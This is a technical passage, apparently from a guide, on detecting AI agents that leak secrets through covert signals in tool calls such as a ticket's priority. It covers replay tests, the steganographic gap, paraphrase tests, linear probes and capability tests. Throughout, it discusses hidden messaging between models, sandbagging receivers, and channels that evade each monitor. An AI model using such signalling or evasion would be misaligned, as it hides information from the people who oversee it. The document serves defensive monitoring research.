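The number of runs needed depends on how strongly the secret affects the agent. If an agent always writes "high" when the sale is on and "medium" when it is off, ten runs are enough, because an agent that ignored the emails would produce that pattern less than once in 1,000 tries. If the secret only raises the rate of "high" from 5% to 10%, the defender needs about 1,200 runs with each secret to keep false alarms and misses to 1% each.

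The defender can use the same runs to test other features, such as the due date, the length of the notes or the order of calls. Each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18%. A difference of four standard errors would still be unlikely to arise by chance. The defender should also compare whole tickets, because a secret can affect which values appear together in two fields without changing how often each value appears.

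### From a difference to a number of bits

Mutual information, the measure used earlier for what gets through a channel, is here the average number of bits that a ticket reveals about the secret. With X as the secret and Y as the priority, the earlier formula can also be written as

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Across all 400 runs, half the tickets are high priority, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Within each version of the emails, the split is 60 to 40, which has an entropy of 0.971 bits. The difference is about 0.03 bits per ticket, so sending a 128-bit key would take roughly 4,400 tickets, even with the best possible coding.

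Sending a yes-or-no secret takes far fewer tickets. If the agent keeps sending the same answer, a receiver who goes with the majority across 65 tickets will be right about 95% of the time.

Small samples tend to inflate this estimate, as noted earlier. The Miller-Madow correction subtracts the average size of the error. If every combination of secret and field value occurs in the sample, it works out as

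corrected I = estimated I − (K_X − 1)(K_Y − 1) / (2N ln 2)

where K_X is the number of secrets, K_Y is the number of field values, and N is the total number of runs. For two secrets, two priorities and 400 runs, the correction is 0.0018 bits. It lowers the estimate from 0.029 to 0.027 bits and raises the number of tickets for a 128-bit key to about 4,700.

The correction matters more for fields with many values. If the notes had 50 different wordings in those 400 runs, the correction would be 0.088 bits, three times the leak through the priority. Without it, an honest agent could appear to be leaking. If nearly every note is unique, even the corrected figure is unreliable, so the defender first has to sort the notes into a few groups, for example by length or by which facts they mention. The test will then miss any signal carried by differences within a group.

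Metere applies the same correction when testing the monitor, and describes the result for a destroyed channel as exactly zero. In a replay test, an agent that leaks nothing gets zero only on average, and with two secrets and two priorities its estimate will be positive about a third of the time. To check whether a positive estimate could be due to chance, the defender can shuffle the secrets among the 400 runs, recalculate the estimate, and repeat this a thousand times. If the shuffled data often produce an estimate as large as the real one, the real one is weak evidence of a leak.

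### What a replay needs

The defender has to guess which secret might be leaking. If the agent is signalling a customer's diagnosis, changing the news about the sale will have no effect. Replacing the whole mailbox would cover more secrets but also change information the agent is supposed to use, such as an earlier complaint about the same printer.

A shift shows that the secret affected the ticket, but not that the agent meant to send a signal. Perhaps the lawyers need the printer for the sale contracts, which would make the fault more urgent. Even then, the ticket queue would reveal something about the sale, so the company would still have to decide whether to accept the leak.

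The task must also be repeatable. Saved tool replies work only while the agent repeats its earlier requests. If it searches for something new, the defender needs a simulated tool that can answer. Both copies must include everything that sets up the channel, including planted instructions, earlier tickets and any key that determines what "high" means.

Some secrets vary naturally across ordinary logs, so a defender can sometimes look for a channel without running the agent again. For example, a help-desk agent that knows employees' medical needs handles tickets for people with and without a given condition, and the defender can compare the priorities it assigned to the two groups. However, the priorities may differ for legitimate reasons. Someone who can't climb stairs has a stronger claim to a working printer on the same floor. The comparison is therefore best for finding fields to test by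 replay.

### The steganographic gap

A replay can detect that a secret affects a message without identifying anyone who can read it. Anwar and colleagues approach the problem from the receiver's side. They give the same message to the suspected receiver and to a trusted reader, a model of similar ability that doesn't know the code, and measure how much it helps each of them with a task. If U is the score on that task, then

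I_receiver = U(receiver with the message) − U(receiver without it)

I_reader = U(reader with the message) − U(reader without it)

steganographic gap = I_receiver − I_reader

Dividing the difference I_receiver − I_reader by I_receiver gives the normalised gap, 1 − I_reader / I_receiver, which is the share of the message's usefulness that the reader can't access.

Suppose two models must say whether the sale is going ahead. Without the tickets, both are right half the time. With them, the receiver is right 90% of the time and the reader 54%. Their gains are 40 and 4 percentage points, so the gap is 36 points and the normalised gap is 0.9.

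This comparison can expose a message even if the tickets have exactly their usual frequencies. Cachin's bound rules out detection from the outputs alone in that case, but here the defender also observes what the receiver does with them. The gap depends on how much the message helps with the task, so one hidden bit about the sale could produce a large gap, while a long message about something else would produce none. As with a replay, the defender has to guess what is leaking, in this case to choose a task that depends on it, and also needs the right answers for scoring.

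The method works under three conditions:

- The defender can capture the message and show it to both models.
- The defender can test their responses safely, without real-world effects.
- The hidden information affects the receiver's behaviour during the test.

Saved tickets meet the first condition, and a test system can meet the second. The third would fail if the receiver stored a stolen key and used it a month later.

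The defender also needs the receiver, or something that can stand in for it. If the defender suspects that a model is writing to a copy of itself, they can run the copy. They will not have access to an outside attacker's decoder. But if they have found the attacker's planted instructions, a model given those instructions may be able to stand in for one.

### Results from reasoning and summaries

Anwar and colleagues measured the gap on models' written reasoning and on loan summaries, but not on tool arguments. In one experiment, they trained models to track coin flips using codewords for heads and tails. One model had two codewords for each outcome. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the trusted reader had learned none of the codewords, 0.29 when it had learned one for each outcome, and about zero when the same model served as both receiver and reader.

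The number of unknown codewords does not determine the gap. In another pairing, the reader also lacked two codewords, but the gap was 0.70. A reader that knows part of a code can apparently work out much of the rest.

The gap is zero when anyone can read the code. In another test, the researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summaries alone. The training data always favoured one nationality, and the model learned to describe the two groups in different tones. Judging by income and expenses would have given the right answer 70% of the time, but the model reached about 90%. An untrained model given the same summaries did just as well, so there was no positive gap.

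The steganographic gap misses leaks that the trusted reader can also notice, which is a serious weakness for a defender worried about leaks. If the ticket agent writes gloomier notes when the sale is off, anyone who notices the tone can learn that it is off. The gap would be zero because the trusted reader can notice the tone too. Replaying the run with changed emails could still detect the leak.

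The same blind spot could affect tests of a model writing to its own copies. A third copy may read an obvious signal the same way as the first two, which would make it a poor trusted reader. Anwar and colleagues found some evidence of this with a version of GPT-4.1 they had trained to reason in a cipher. Readers based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than readers based on GPT-5. Shared habits may explain this, though the researchers also suggest that stricter safety training made the newer models less willing to decode the text.

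A reader that is too weak causes the opposite problem, because it can miss information that isn't hidden. In one of the loan tests, the reader's accuracy rose from 48% to 65% when it rewrote each summary in its own style before deciding, and much of the apparent gap disappeared. Comparing several readers of different ability makes this mistake less likely.

The receiver could also sandbag, which means doing badly on purpose to hide what it understands. Anwar and colleagues argue that sandbagging is harder here than in an ordinary test. A receiver that ignored the message completely would look odd, and matching the reader's score would require information about the reader's ability. Keeping the reader's identity secret therefore makes sandbagging more difficult.

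### Paraphrase tests

If a model hides information in its choice of words, rewording the text should destroy the information and make the text less useful. Anthropic used this idea to check whether a model's reasoning contains anything that an ordinary reader can't see:

1. Collect written reasoning from a model after reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards successful answers.
2. Have another model paraphrase the reasoning.
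3. Train one copy of the original base model on the unaltered reasoning and another on the paraphrases.
4. Compare the two copies on new problems.

If the copy trained on paraphrases does clearly worse, the original wording may have contained something useful. Anthropic found little difference on maths problems and concluded that encoded reasoning did not play a significant role. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic later used the same method to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6.

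They object that either result can mislead. The two copies may perform equally well because the paraphrases preserved the hidden information, or because the base model could not learn the code from the examples. The copy trained on paraphrases may do worse because the paraphraser removed ordinary reasoning steps.

To test the paraphrasing step, they trained models to use six ways of hiding an applicant's nationality in loan summaries. Given the original summaries, a model that knew the code made the right decision every time. They then rewrote the summaries with a mild prompt adapted from Anthropic's and with a more aggressive one. The last column gives the steganographic gap on the original summaries, in percentage points.

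| Where the signal was | Right after mild rewrite | Right after aggressive rewrite | Gap before rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters in headings | 100% | 61% | 52 |
| Style of lists | 96% | 74% | 34 |
| Choice between two synonyms | 84% | 38% | 28 |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% | 27 |
| Invented categories of risk | 100% | 95% | 48 |
| Favourable or unfavourable view of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 28 |

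The mild rewrite fully removed only the signal in the choice between active and passive sentences. The aggressive rewrite weakened all four signals in form and wording but barely affected the two in meaning. Some of the synonym signal may have survived the aggressive rewrite. If approvals and rejections are equally common, a receiver that scored 38% could reverse every answer and be right 62% of the time.

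The aggressive rewrite also introduced factual errors into 16% of the summaries the researchers checked. In one case, it reported a year's expenses as a month's. A model trained on text like this could do worse even if the original contained no hidden code.

The criticism is a convincing warning about paraphrasing, but it is less damaging to Anthropic's result on maths. The researchers planted the codes themselves, and they measured whether the signals survived rewriting but did not train new models on the rewritten text. Each summary also needed to carry only one bit, whereas a model hiding whole steps of a maths solution would need much more information to survive the rewrite.

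Tool calls are more like the loan summaries, because the receiver may need only a short signal. A paraphrase test would also miss a signal in a ticket's priority, because paraphrasing doesn't change the priority.

A defender could adapt the test to a case where one agent may be signalling to another through its tickets. The defender would standardize details that should not matter, such as key order and wording, and check whether the second agent then behaves differently. If it does, it was responding to one of those details. This could happen without covert signalling, since models sometimes react to irrelevant differences in wording.

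### Looking inside the model

A defender who can read the model's internal activity may not need to find the code in its outputs to detect a covert channel. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) studied models that an attacker had trained to take a four-letter secret from the prompt and hide it in a fluent reply. They argue that changes in word frequencies are weak evidence of such tampering, because ordinary extra training also changes how a model writes.

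Instead, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the hidden bits from a model's internal activity. They recorded this activity while the models wrote 1,000 replies, each with a different known secret. If the defender knew how the code divided up words, probes on the last layer usually predicted the bits with 95% to 100% accuracy in tampered models, compared with about 60% in untouched ones.

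Another type of probe did not need the code. It predicted the secret itself, and Westphal and colleagues scored how closely the prediction resembled the real secret. In a control experiment, they scrambled the bits so that nobody could decode the secret from the text. This probe still distinguished the tampered model from the untouched one in six of eight cases, compared with three of eight for the probes that predicted individual bits.

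The comparison with an untouched model is essential, because any model that reads a secret may represent it internally. Finding news of the sale inside the ticket agent might only show that the agent has read the emails. The defender would have to find that the news is unusually easy for a probe to detect when the agent chooses the priority. Westphal and colleagues compared tampered models with untouched ones, so their results don't show how often a model with harmless extra training would raise a false alarm.

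Probes also need access to a model's internal activity, and many companies lack it. A company running an open model can record this activity, but a customer using a model through an outside provider generally cannot. Westphal and colleagues also warn that an attacker may find a way to train models so that linear probes miss the secret.

### Testing for the ability to hide information

Another approach is to test whether a model can hide information at all. *NEST* (2026) found that frontier models could manage only the simplest steganographic reasoning, such as acrostics, in toy counting tasks. It concluded that AI agents did not yet need monitoring for steganography, although the models' abilities were improving.

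That conclusion is too broad for tool calls, because a model could fail a test of hidden reasoning and still be able to send a hidden message. Steganographic reasoning requires a model to work through a problem inside text that looks innocent, while the ticket agent only has to send an answer it already knows. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) found that models learned hidden messaging more readily than steganographic reasoning, whether the researchers used examples in the prompt, reinforcement learning or training on demonstrations.

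Prompting alone may also fail to reveal an ability that a model has. In December 2026, Shiromani's *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* proposed looking at transfer learning, where training on one task affects how well a model does on another, for signs that a given model can reason steganographically. Knowing whether it can would help in judging how far to trust its written reasoning. Like NEST, the work concerns reasoning, so it doesn't directly test for messages in tool calls.

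Testing whether a model can send covert signals doesn't show whether it does. Encoding a yes-or-no signal in a ticket's priority takes so little ability that a model passing the test should hardly change what a defender expects.

### Choosing a test

| Test | What the defender needs | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing existing logs | The secret behind each call | Secrets that never vary in the logs | Ruling out innocent explanations |
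| Replay with a changed secret | A guess at the secret and a repeatable task | Other secrets, and channels that the test conditions don't trigger | Hundreds of runs or more for each secret |
| Steganographic gap | The receiver or a stand-in, a trusted reader, and a task with known answers | Public codes and delayed effects | Finding a comparable reader and running both models |
| Training on paraphrases | Many examples and the ability to train the base model | Signals that survive paraphrasing | Training two models |
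| Internal probes | Access to internal activity, known secrets and a clean model | Tampering that leaves no signal a simple probe can read | Recording activity and training probes |
| Tests of ability | The model and, for some tests, the ability to train it | Whether the model uses the ability | Building tasks that bring the ability out |

A company can compare existing logs today if it can match each call to the secret the agent knew at the time. It can also measure the steganographic gap on saved calls if it has a plausible receiver, but nobody has yet shown how well this works on tool arguments. Training on paraphrases is a poor fit because it leaves semantic choices unchanged and requires the company to train models.

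Replay is the best test for the ticket agent because the company knows which secret it is worried about, printer faults are easy to repeat, and a priority field has few possible values. To run it, the company would have to save the emails, instructions and tool replies behind each ticket, not just the finished tickets. It would also have to secure that archive, which would contain the same secrets the test is meant to protect.
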